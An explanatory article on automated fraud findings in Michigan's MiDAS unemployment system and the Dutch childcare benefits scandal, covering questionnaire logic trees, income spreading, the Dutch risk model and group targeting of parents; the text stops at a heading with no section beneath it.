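# Automated fraud findings and sanctions in Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

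## What were the two schemes, and what is an automated fraud finding?

The U.S. state of Michigan used a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run its unemployment insurance from 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS also decided fraud cases. In tens of thousands of them it concluded, without staff involvement, that a claimant had committed fraud, and the state later withdrew most of those decisions. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), which ran from the mid-2000s to 2019, the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefit of tens of thousands of parents or demanded it back, and treated many of them as fraudsters on weak or mistaken grounds. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

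Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, classes both cases as "robo-adjudication", together with Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme for raising welfare debts. The term fits Michigan better than the Netherlands. MiDAS applied fixed rules and issued the decisions itself. The Dutch software was a risk classification model, trained on past cases to score new applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Those scores determined whom officials would examine, and the officials then decided what happened to the parent. Many parents also came under suspicion without the model playing any part, for instance because investigators distrusted the agency that had found them a childminder.

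A fraud determination is a formal decision that a claimant intentionally misled the agency, and it brings repayment and penalties. It is automated, in the strict sense, when software carries the case from the first flag to the issued decision. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit that benefit recipients brought over MiDAS, the Eastern District of Michigan called this auto-adjudication, in which the system generates a flag, then a questionnaire, then a determination. Michigan's computer-only decisions meet that definition, but most of the Dutch ones do not, although they too could require a parent to repay several years' benefit.

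### The two affairs in outline

Michigan built MiDAS when it was short of money. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent, and by 2010 the Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In 2011 the agency and its contractors began to develop software that would auto-adjudicate as much of the claims process as possible, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals ruling in the same lawsuit. MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013. It paid benefits and collected employers' unemployment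 taxes, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The UIA switched off auto-adjudication for fraud in August 2015 but kept the rest of the system. It finished reviewing the old fraud cases in August 2017, and in January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement with about 3,000 claimants. The agency replaced MiDAS with a system called MiUI on 9 November 2026, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

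The Dutch affair has no comparable start date, because it grew out of the ordinary running of a benefit. Parliament adopted the Childcare Act in 2004. Some childminding agencies soon abused the scheme, and when investigators caught one in 2009, the tax authority billed the parents who had used it. In 2013, news reports of organised fraud involving other benefits led parliament to insist on stricter controls, and the authority set up a team to find suspect childcare businesses. The following year it classed some 300 clients of a single agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, criticised that case in August 2017, and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* brought it to wide attention in September 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for disputes over the benefit, stopped supporting the authority's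 strict reading of the law. A parliamentary inquiry then concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet fell soon afterwards.

### How unemployment benefit works in Michigan

Unemployment insurance pays a temporary income to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Employers fund it through a tax. In Michigan, the weekly benefit is 4.1 percent of what the person earned in the best-paid quarter of a recent year, up to $530, and it lasts between 14 and 26 weeks (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *A Handbook for Unemployed Workers*, 2026).

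To keep receiving benefits, claimants have to "certify", or confirm for each week that they were out of work, able to work and looking for a job. Until November 2026 they did this every two weeks, answering for both weeks at once; under MiUI they do it weekly. Part-time work is allowed but reduces the payment, so claimants must also state what they earned. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explains in *General Questions After Filing* that earnings belong to the week in which the person did the work, not the week in which the pay arrived. Someone who copies the figure from a pay slip into the wrong week has therefore made a false statement without meaning to. Earnings also include items that a layperson might not expect, such as holiday pay or severance.

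The agency also gets information about a claimant's earnings from employers, who report wages after each quarter ends. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2026) set 27 April as the deadline for the first quarter of 2026, so it might have paid benefit for a week in early January more than three months before it could check that week against the employer's figures.

Quarterly wage records are also coarse. Suppose a worker earns $800 a week for the first nine weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and truthfully certifies that they had no earnings in the remaining four weeks. The employer truthfully reports $7,200 for the quarter. That total doesn't show that the wages stopped before the benefit began, so an agency that looks only at the two records will see a person who had wages and unemployment benefit in the same three months. Quarterly totals are good enough for setting the level of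 a benefit, but not for testing what somebody did in a particular week, at least until someone asks the employer which weeks the money was for. MiDAS drew conclusions about weeks from those totals, and many of its errors came from doing so.

### Overpayment and fraud

An overpayment is a benefit that a person received without being entitled to it, whether or not they were at fault. According to the UIA, an overpayment can result from a mistake in certifying, a week in which the claimant was too ill to work, or a deliberate lie. Fraud covers only the last case, where the claimant knowingly gave false information, or hid something that mattered, in order to get the money.

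The UIA investigates what it calls misrepresentation whenever a claimant's information conflicts with the agency's. For example, a claimant may report a layoff while the employer reports that the person quit. According to the agency, the investigation can end in a finding of no misrepresentation, unintentional misrepresentation, or intentional misrepresentation, which is fraud. The same conflict between two records can lead to any of these findings. Comparing records can show that something needs explaining and, with good enough data, that the agency paid too much. But evidence of what the claimant knew or intended has to come from elsewhere, such as the claimant's explanation, a pattern of repeated omissions, or a document that the claimant must have read.

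The order of the questions about overpayment and fraud also matters. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the results of the UIA's review of its fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency first asked whether it had overpaid the claimant and, only if it had, whether the claimant had attempted fraud. In most of the cases it reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the employer's quarterly wages turned out not to belong to the weeks for which the person had claimed benefits, so they did not conflict with the claim.

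A reversal is the withdrawal of a fraud determination, and it does not by itself show that the claimant was entitled to the benefit. Some of the people Michigan cleared of fraud still owed the agency an ordinary debt. That does little to justify the original decisions, because the agency had accused all of them of dishonesty and attached penalties to the accusation.

### How childcare benefit works in the Netherlands

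Dutch parents buy childcare from a centre or through a childminding agency, and the state refunds part of the price. The benefit is open to households in which every parent works, studies or follows a civic integration course. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment is responsible for the policy, and the Tax and Customs Administration's Benefits division (*Toeslagen*) pays and reclaims the money.

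The share that the state pays falls as income rises. Around 2020, it ranged from 96 percent of the hourly price for the poorest households to about a third for the richest. The state paid this share only up to a maximum hourly price, which the government sets each year, and for at most 230 hours a month for each child. The parent must pay the rest, called the parental contribution, as a condition of the benefit, and the Benefits division could demand proof of payment.

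Parents cannot know in January what their household will earn that year or how many hours of childcare it will use. The Benefits division therefore pays monthly advances based on the parents' estimates. After the year ends, when the actual income and hours are known, it pays the difference if the advances were too low and asks for the excess back if they were too high.

In an invented example, a family uses 100 hours of childcare a month at €7 an hour, which costs €8,400 a year. At a benefit rate of 80 percent, the state advances €6,720 and the parents owe the remaining €1,680. If one parent gets a better job in the summer and the family's final income lowers the rate to 70 percent, the correct benefit is €5,880 and the family has to return €840. Nobody has done anything wrong, and such debts are routine in a system of advances.

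The scandal arose from how the Benefits division handled less routine cases. For years, if the same parents could prove they had paid only €1,000 of their €1,680 contribution, the division would reclaim the whole €6,720 rather than a proportionate part. A missing signature could also lead it to reclaim the full amount. Poorer families stood to lose the most because the state had been paying nearly all of their childcare costs, so they had more to return. Some parents had never handled the money, since the benefit could go straight to the childcare provider.

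Both countries pay first and check later, because a person without wages needs the benefit now and a parent has to pay the childminder this month. But if a payment turns out to be wrong, the citizen owes money they have already spent, whoever made the error.

### What a finding sets in motion

A clawback is a demand to repay benefits already received. It can follow from a simple overpayment or from fraud, and in the Dutch cases the clawback alone often ran to tens of thousands of euros. A penalty is an additional sum meant to punish. Under Michigan's 2026 rules, a person who commits fraud may have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to one and a half times that amount, so $2,000 in benefits can become a $5,000 debt. Interest adds one percent a month. The penalty scale in the MiDAS years was harsher.

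The UIA can collect a debt without waiting for the debtor to pay. If the person is still drawing unemployment benefit, the agency withholds half of each payment, or all of it in a case of fraud. It can also garnish the person's wages through their employer or intercept their state or federal tax refund. In the Cahoo litigation, the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as built to carry out garnishments and tax refund intercepts, as well as to find discrepancies and decide whether they amounted to fraud.

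The nearest Dutch equivalent to a fraud determination was a label, "intent or gross negligence", that officials attached to a debtor. It mainly affected the terms of repayment. Parents with the label were not eligible for the arrangement open to ordinary debtors, who could pay what they could afford for two years, after which the authority would stop pursuing the remainder.

### Checks before and after a decision

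Prior approval means that a person must agree to a decision before it takes effect. Retrospective review means that someone examines the decision after it takes effect, in an appeal, an audit, a complaint to an ombudsman or a lawsuit. Michigan's formal appeal route is retrospective. Under the 2026 rules, a claimant who disagrees with a determination has 30 days to protest to the UIA. The claimant can then appeal the agency's new decision, called a redetermination, to an administrative law judge, and after that to an appeals commission and the courts.

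The case of Grant Bauserman, which the Michigan Supreme Court set out in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), illustrates the process. Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the UIA sent him two notices, one finding that he had been ineligible and the other that he had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information from it. The agency demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time through the agency's website. The protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. On 16 June 2015, before the dispute was resolved, the agency intercepted his tax refund. It reviewed the information he had submitted only after that. On 30 September 2015 it declared both findings "null and void", as he had been eligible all along and had not misled anyone. The agency then returned the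 money, almost ten months after the accusation.

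## How did MiDAS turn a data mismatch into a fraud finding?

MiDAS turned mismatches into fraud findings through a two-question form. If a claimant failed to return the form in time, or picked certain answers, the program recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency. Penalties and debt collection followed. Judge David Lawson described the process in the December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, and in several other rulings in the Cahoo lawsuit. He ruled before any trial, based on contracts, agency documents and sworn testimony, and the parties disagreed about who was responsible for the design.

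### The flag and the questionnaire

A case could begin with cross-matching, a quarter-by-quarter comparison of wages and benefits. MiDAS flagged a case as potentially fraudulent if an employer had paid someone in the same quarter that the person received benefits, as the Eastern District of Michigan explained when it ruled on whether the lawsuit could proceed as a class action. MiDAS therefore also flagged honest people who had lost a job mid-quarter and claimed promptly.

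Staff could also open a case by hand when an employer objected to a claim. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, received benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer, the staffing company Randstad, told the UIA that she had quit, which would normally disqualify her. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014.

MiDAS then generated a questionnaire, Form 1713. This was the one step that staff could not carry out themselves. If claimants had chosen paperless correspondence, MiDAS posted the form to their online account and sent a generic email that asked them to check the account but did not mention fraud. They had 10 days to respond. Other claimants got the form by mail and had 14 days.

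The form contained very little about the accusation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the typical text began: "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." The form didn't identify the question or the evidence. It warned that if the claimant failed to respond, the agency would decide on the information it had, and it listed the penalties for intentional falsehoods, but it didn't warn that the agency would treat silence as one.

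The agency's older forms had been more informative. In 2012 it used one to tell Hyon Pak, another plaintiff, that his employer had documented an overpayment, that this would result in a fraud finding, and that the employer had reported him for not turning up to work. Pak could reply in his own words.

Form 1713 instead offered fixed choices. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The second was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", with eight possible answers:

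1. The claimant needed the money.
2. The claimant had not yet received their pay when they reported to the agency.
3. They had reported their net pay instead of their gross pay.
4. They had not understood how to report their earnings or why they had left the job.
5. They thought the employer was reporting the earnings for them.
6. Someone else had certified for them.
7. Someone else had filed the claim for them.
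8. Other.

Most of the form's answer options were explanations for a mistake. A claimant who had reported everything correctly had no suitable option except "Other", and could not easily tell from the form what needed explaining.

### What the logic tree did with the reply

MiDAS used a logic tree, which is a fixed set of if-then rules. The first rule checked whether the claimant had returned a questionnaire in time. If they hadn't, MiDAS concluded by default that they had knowingly misrepresented or concealed information. The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment agencies, examined Michigan's practices in 2015 and found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it reviewed had been decided automatically after the claimant didn't return the questionnaire.

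For claimants who did reply, answers 1, 6 and 7 to the second question led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied intent when answering the first.

These answers are poor evidence of dishonesty. An unemployed person asked why they thought they were entitled to benefits might well reply that they needed the money. Someone who struggles with websites or automated phone lines might ask a relative to certify for them. And if a stranger had filed a claim in somebody's name, the victim would be treated as the culprit for choosing answer 7.

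Cross-matching could not show intent, so the evidence for it had to come from the questionnaire. But MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent from the answers. Staff sometimes made the decision instead of MiDAS, using the same logic trees.

In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, an agency spokesman cited federal rules on timeliness and said that the agency eventually had to make a decision on open cases. This is a reasonable defence of deciding about an overpayment on incomplete information, since the claimant has had a chance to correct the figures. But it doesn't explain why the agency also had to find fraud. It could have demanded the money back without finding that the claimant had lied.

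### Notices, penalties and collection

MiDAS usually made its decisions at night and then automatically issued three documents. One notice of determination gave the reason for the overpayment, and a second contained the fraud finding. Both were called Form 1302 and had the same title, but they did not refer to each other and often had different case numbers. The third document listed the overpayments and the amount the claimant now owed.

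Cahoo received her notices in May 2015. In the first, the UIA said that she had left Randstad "due to other personal reasons" and was therefore disqualified. In the second, it explained the fraud finding only by saying that her actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". It did not say why it thought she had lied.

A fraud finding also ended any current benefits and cancelled the past wages on which the claim was based, so the person could not use those wages to qualify again.

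The penalty depended on the size of the overpayment:

| Overpaid benefits | First finding | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $500 | 2 times the overpayment | 4 times the overpayment |
| $500 or more | 4 times the overpayment | 4 times the overpayment |

The claimant had to pay this penalty and interest on top of repaying the benefits. Before interest, a $499 overpayment would lead to a first penalty of $998 and a total debt of $1,497, while a $500 overpayment would lead to a penalty of $2,000 and a debt of $2,500. Cahoo's alleged overpayment was $7,095, so her penalty was $28,380. Wanda Stokes, the state official then reviewing the agency, told the Associated Press (2017) that Michigan's financial penalties for unemployment fraud were the highest in the country.

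Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS sent a demand letter, Form 1088, for the benefits, penalty and interest. If they still did not pay, it sent requests to the federal and state tax authorities to intercept their refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the UIA garnished their wages.

Staff had some part in the last of these steps. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that MiDAS automatically sent monthly statements, set up payment plans and started tax intercepts. Before a garnishment, her unit checked whether the claimant was behind on payments and sent a letter announcing the garnishment, and the claimant could negotiate a payment plan. But the unit was not responsible for checking whether the fraud finding was correct. When claimants called with questions about the decision, her staff told them to hang up and call customer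 service.

### Income spreading

The wage figures in these cases were sometimes estimates. The UIA asked employers to itemise a claimant's earnings for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter. If an employer gave only the total, MiDAS divided it by 13 and assigned the same amount to every week, a practice called income spreading.

The worker in the earlier example earned $7,200 in the first nine weeks of a quarter and then lost the job. MiDAS divides the total by 13 and assigns $553.85 to every week, including the four without work. If the worker received $300 a week in benefits during those four weeks, and earnings of $553.85 would have reduced that benefit to zero, the agency appears to have overpaid $1,200. A fraud finding would add a $4,800 penalty. The worker and the employer both told the truth, and their reports conflict only because MiDAS divided the earnings by 13.

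Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* describes a case that fits this pattern. A woman it calls Sue started a job on 14 February 2014, but the state's records showed her earning from the beginning of January. Income spreading would produce this record, because it assigns part of a first-quarter total to every week from January to March. An employer's mistake could also produce it. The agency said Sue had illegally obtained about $2,200 in benefits and owed $9,000 in penalties.

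The problem could also occur when employers reported weekly figures. Theresa Martin of Kewadin was collecting benefits while working a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment for each week, while her employer reported what she had actually earned that week. The two sets of figures should have matched over the two weeks, but they differed week by week, and MiDAS treated the differences as fraud. According to Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), she had received about $2,000 in benefits and was billed almost $9,000. An administrative law judge dismissed the case almost as soon as the hearing began.

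### Khadija Cole's $733.45 a week

The court record contains the full calculations for another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, who received benefits from March to June 2014. The UIA opened two cases against her, one about vacation pay in a single week in March and the other about wages in the weeks from 5 April to 28 June. MiDAS issued the questionnaire about the wages on 12 February 2015, got no reply, and found fraud on 26 February.

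The agency's notice attributed exactly $733.45 in wages to Cole in each of the 13 weeks. It calculated that she should have received no benefit in any of them, and that it had therefore overpaid her by $362 a week:

- Overpayment: 13 × $362 = $4,706
- Penalty: 4 × $4,706 = $18,824

Identical weekly wages do not prove income spreading, since a salaried employee may also earn the same amount each week. But the 13 weeks match the second quarter of the year, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan accepted the notice as evidence that the agency had flagged her because of the formula.

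Cole's actual earnings are less clear. She said she never received the questionnaires, although somebody often logged in to her account. In 2017, while in bankruptcy, she signed an agreement with the UIA in which she admitted fraud and the agency agreed to settle a larger debt for $7,523.83. Her case shows how MiDAS arrived at the figures, but it doesn't establish that she was innocent.

Lawson thought the agency could use income spreading to investigate an overpayment, but that it was neither fair nor impartial to find someone guilty of fraud only because their report conflicted with an average. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to keep obtaining wage records that it could match to particular weeks.

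### Lost, unreadable and old records

MiDAS also accused claimants because it lacked information they had already given the agency. The *Detroit Free Press* obtained internal records and appeal decisions suggesting that some data was lost in the move from the old mainframe. According to the newspaper's report, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, some records had become so corrupted that staff could no longer reproduce them even with the old system.

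Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013, less than two months before MiDAS went live. He told the agency he had quit, and it denied him benefits. MiDAS later accused him of fraud. At his hearing, the agency's representative confirmed that Kester had reported the facts accurately and conceded that there had been no fraud. The accusation makes sense only if MiDAS did not have his report.

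CSG Government Solutions, the consulting firm managing the project, mentioned similar difficulties in its progress reports. In May 2014 it noted that staff working on earnings cases from the old system often could not find the original documents. By September 2014, cases from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload.

New documents could go missing too. Staff had to scan replies sent by fax or post, and CSG reported that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS". Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in an archive called FileNet. MiDAS could not read scans in FileNet, so it never processed the form, and a judge later reversed the fraud finding against him. Unless staff entered a scanned reply by hand, MiDAS could not distinguish it from a failure to reply, which the logic tree treated as fraud.

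The error at first worked in Gregory Saltzman's favour. He opened a new claim in October 2013 but did not register for work, which was a condition for receiving benefits. The system did not detect this during the changeover and paid him until February 2014. The agency then accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties. The judge who cleared him pointed out that failing to register could never have helped him obtain benefits.

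These cases show that missing data led to false accusations, but not how often. State officials would neither confirm nor deny to the *Free Press* that the data conversion had failed. The agency's spokesman told WDET that nothing was wrong with the system and that employers had supplied inaccurate information. Some employers certainly did, or supplied only quarterly totals. But that can't explain Kester's or Gazza's case, because their information had reached the agency.

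Searching old claims made matters worse. Michigan law at the time gave the UIA six years to issue a fraud determination, and the agency configured MiDAS to search the whole period. A witness confirmed in testimony quoted by InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* that the search covered the main part of the Great Recession, when claims were unusually high. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, told Michigan Public (2017) that the errors might go back to 2007. For a case that old, the paperwork might be gone, and the employer might no longer have weekly figures. The claimant, who had long since stopped checking the benefits account, might never see the questionnaire.

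### Who designed what

The UIA wrote the rules. Clayton Tierney, who led the project for the UIA, testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. The agency intended from the start for MiDAS to decide cases automatically, even when a party did not answer the questionnaire. Its request for bids from software companies required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and specified that the system should decide a case on existing information if a party did not respond.

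Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted MiDAS to help it pay only eligible people, handle claims faster, and eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its workforce. The project took 26 months and cost $44.4 million. Soon after the launch, the number of people the agency suspected of fraud rose to about five times the average under the old system.

At least one senior official objected to the rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the UIA until 2011 and later headed its policy group, testified that he repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud. He wanted the agency to make such findings only on "competent material and substantial evidence". He said his advice went unheeded. But he acknowledged that he had not reviewed the legality of income spreading or checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient.

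FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 and built MiDAS by adapting its existing GenTax product to the agency's needs. It also trained the staff and agreed to develop templates for the system's letters, though witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the wording. In December 2012, SAS Institute contracted to supply fraud-detection software whose results would feed into MiDAS, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*.

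CSG had been an adviser since early 2010 and later became project manager as well. It told the UIA that staff were too reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh, and that the agency should reverse this culture. It proposed removing questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as the option to say that an overpayment had resulted from a mistake. It wanted the agency to emphasise that staff could find intentional misrepresentation even when a claimant did not respond. CSG also proposed income spreading, but as a way to calculate overpayments when the employer had not replied and the claimant had given no credible figures.

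Other parts of CSG's advice would have protected claimants. CSG suggested using the questionnaire to tell claimants that the inquiry was about fraud, that their employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, and how much they might have to pay. The UIA left all of this out of Form 1713. CSG also recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one, although agreeing with the system would have been easier because disagreeing would have required a manager's approval. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the state's request for bids, which CSG helped develop and which called for decisions without staff.

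### The companies' defence

FAST and CSG argued that the UIA alone was responsible. They said that they had not decided claims, collected debts or set policy, and that the agency had told them what to build. CSG's chief executive, John Walsworth, said his company had no power to set the logic trees and never operated the software. FAST added that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith at a time when no law prohibited automated decisions on unemployment claims. The companies also called auto-adjudication a "myth", because MiDAS did not use artificial intelligence and, in their view, agency staff had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases.

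Lawson agreed that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", but thought this irrelevant because the plaintiffs were complaining about rigid rules. He also rejected FAST's account of the law. A Michigan statute in force while the company was building MiDAS required the UIA to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and a computer program was not a representative. A contractor also could not escape liability merely by following orders it had reason to question.

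He thought FAST had a better argument than CSG that it did not cause the harm, because FAST seemed to have had little control over the agency's choice of rules. CSG had advised the agency on those rules, so it could foresee the results. In March 2021 he decided that a jury should hear the claims against both companies, and those against Geskey and Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from 2014 to 2017. That ruling meant only that there was enough evidence for a trial. In June 2023 a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised Michigan's use of the system but ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

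## How did Dutch parents come to be treated as fraudsters?

Four separate practices turned Dutch parents into suspects and debtors, though no computer program issued fraud findings the way MiDAS did. A risk model selected applications for checking. An anti-fraud team treated all the clients of a suspect childminding agency as suspects. Under a strict reading of the law, a small shortfall led to a demand for the whole year's benefit. Parents labelled as culpable debtors were then denied an affordable repayment plan. A parent could be affected by one of these practices without the others, but some were affected by several.

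### From fast payment to fraud control

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, traced the problems to the design of the benefit. In 2004 the Council of State, which both advises on bills and judges disputes, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet left it out, arguing in effect that the Benefits division had to process claims mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt this. Politicians also wanted the new benefits to start quickly. Until 2011 the division's computer system was so poor that staff could only check claims after paying them, sometimes as much as five years later.

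This left room for abuse. In the spring of 2013 the press exposed a flagrant case, soon known as the Bulgarian fraud, in which a gang had brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected housing and healthcare benefits in their names. The case did not involve childcare, but Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, told the Benefits division's staff that "enough is enough" and promised parliament more checks before payment. He warned that honest people might have to wait longer for their money.

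Under a plan that ran until 2019, the division received €25 million a year for extra monitoring and had to earn it back by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. Savings counted towards this target whether they came from correcting honest mistakes or stopping fraud. Gerard Blankestijn, the division's director at the time, testified that the savings came from regular work, such as turning down applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. Staff called the plan the "fraud business case", which he thought had been a poor name.

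### The risk classification model

In 2013 the division began using the risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The fullest technical account is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report for which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) inspected the division's systems and questioned its staff.

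The model was a scorecard, developed from past correct and incorrect applications, that assigned points to several dozen indicators. These included the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The software added up the points to produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and an application had to score on several indicators to rank near the top. The division retrained the model regularly, so the set of indicators changed over time.

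When a parent reported a change, such as an extra day of childcare a week, the payment system calculated the new benefit and prepared a draft decision. Each month, the model scored that month's applications and changes, and the system held back the riskiest for an official to examine. The system then turned the remaining drafts into formal decisions and queued the advances for payment. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the 100 highest-scoring cases went to staff each month. The division said that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. If the figure of 100 is right, the model sent about 1,200 cases a year to officials, in a scheme that served about 583,000 households.

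The official might check the data without contacting the mother, phone her, ask for documents or invite her to a service counter. The new amount was on hold during the check. If the official approved all or part of it, the division paid the approved amount, along with any arrears. A high score therefore delayed payment, but did not by itself lead to a repayment demand or a finding of fraud. The division's director said the purpose was to catch mistakes early and spare parents a large bill after the end of the year. The harm could end with the delay if a parent's papers were in order, but a missing receipt could lead to a much larger demand because of the all-or-nothing rule.

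The citizenship indicator distinguished only between Dutch and not Dutch. The model counted people with a second nationality as Dutch, and it treated a German applicant the same as a Ghanaian one. According to the director, not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one without other indicators. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018, when the division dropped it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

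Nationality has some bearing on eligibility because a foreigner must live in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify for the benefit, but none of the scorecards contained an indicator for lawful residence. The model raised the scores of foreign parents who were entitled to the benefit, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this discriminatory.

The process was automated up to the selection of parents, after which officials took over. The model could select any parent who applied for the benefit or reported a change, but it was more likely to select a foreign parent than a Dutch one in the same circumstances. It is unclear how many of the selected parents later lost their benefit.

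### The group approach

A family could also come under suspicion because of its childminding agency. In August 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), or combined team for tackling facilitators. A facilitator was someone who organised fraud or made it possible, such as the owner of a fraudulent agency. Tips came from the police, other parts of the tax authority and the municipal health services, which inspect childcare. A tip might concern inconsistent timesheets or too many children at one childminder's home.

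CAF staff visited childminders and agencies but could not stop benefits. They passed their conclusions to the Benefits division, which could. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry committee, the division extensively used what it called a "soft stop" until mid-2016. The division set a future date on which the benefit would end for every client of an agency, and parents had until then to prove they were entitled to it by sending in a large number of documents. Staff checked these with zero tolerance and, under a 2013 management decision, sent no reminders to parents who had not replied.

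Senior officials knew that this would hit innocent people. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the tax authority's managing director, told colleagues that 80 percent of the clients CAF dealt with were "bad" and 20 percent "good". He later testified that he had no particular evidence for the figures and had meant them as a warning. Even if he was right, stopping the benefits of 300 families would wrongly hit 60 of them. Peter Veld, the director general, accepted the approach. That same month the anti-fraud managers lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

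The tone of CAF's work made the problem worse. Its weekly reports used phrases such as "Licence to disturb", and case workers thought it improbable that the parents were acting in good faith. Blankestijn asked for more attention to the tone, which he later called unprofessional and disrespectful. Veld received the same reports and did nothing about them.

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment also targeted childminding agencies through the parents who used them. In early 2014 it proposed a project to drive bad agencies out of business. One of the project's two methods was to stop the benefits of parents with faulty records, which would cut off the agency's income. The plan called them "parents committing fraud". Yet officials knew from the start that many contracts were deficient and that about 80 percent of agencies had no timesheets. The ministry could therefore call parents fraudsters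 because their agency kept poor records. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister who approved the project, testified that he had not realised it would work this way, although the plan described it.

After a tip, staff used database queries to gather information on the agency's clients, including their incomes, addresses, bank accounts and nationalities. Occasionally they also looked up the clients' scores in the risk classification model. The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that a group with much in common, such as family ties, a neighbourhood or a nationality, could point to organised fraud.

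Twice in 2014, staff pulled the records of everyone with a particular nationality. The first search followed a tip about 120 to 150 people, nearly all of whom had claimed false deductions for charitable gifts on their tax returns. The returns came from one internet address, which investigators linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The Benefits division then searched for all Ghanaian nationals who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The analysis showed no clear connection between nationality and abuse. The tax authority said it took no further action, but the regulator could not confirm this.

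A month later, two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case became active again, and staff retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. They considered 246 of the applicants risky and decided to write to them.

### CAF 11

The best-known group case began with two tips from the municipal health service in 2011 about Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. CAF followed up the tips in 2013 under the code name "Hawaï" and visited childminders sixteen times late that year.

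On 10 April 2014, managers in the Benefits division decided to stop the benefit of about 302 parents. One of them, who also worked for CAF, issued the order. The form gave no reason, or at least not a sufficient one. CAF staff did not visit Dadim itself to examine its books until late May. They then discussed the case with the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutors, and together they found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

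That conclusion removed the reason for suspecting Dadim's clients, but the division kept treating them as potential fraudsters. The Dutch House of Representatives' committee found that one missing piece of evidence was enough to make a family repay several years of benefit. In November 2019, a government advisory committee described the group approach in CAF 11 as institutional bias.

No algorithm chose Dadim or ordered the stop to parents' benefits. All the parents had in common was that they used the same agency, and the division acted before examining them individually. It used similar methods in other CAF cases. CAF's investigations of childcare businesses hardly ever led to prosecutions, but they often led the division to stop parents' benefits.

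### The all-or-nothing rule

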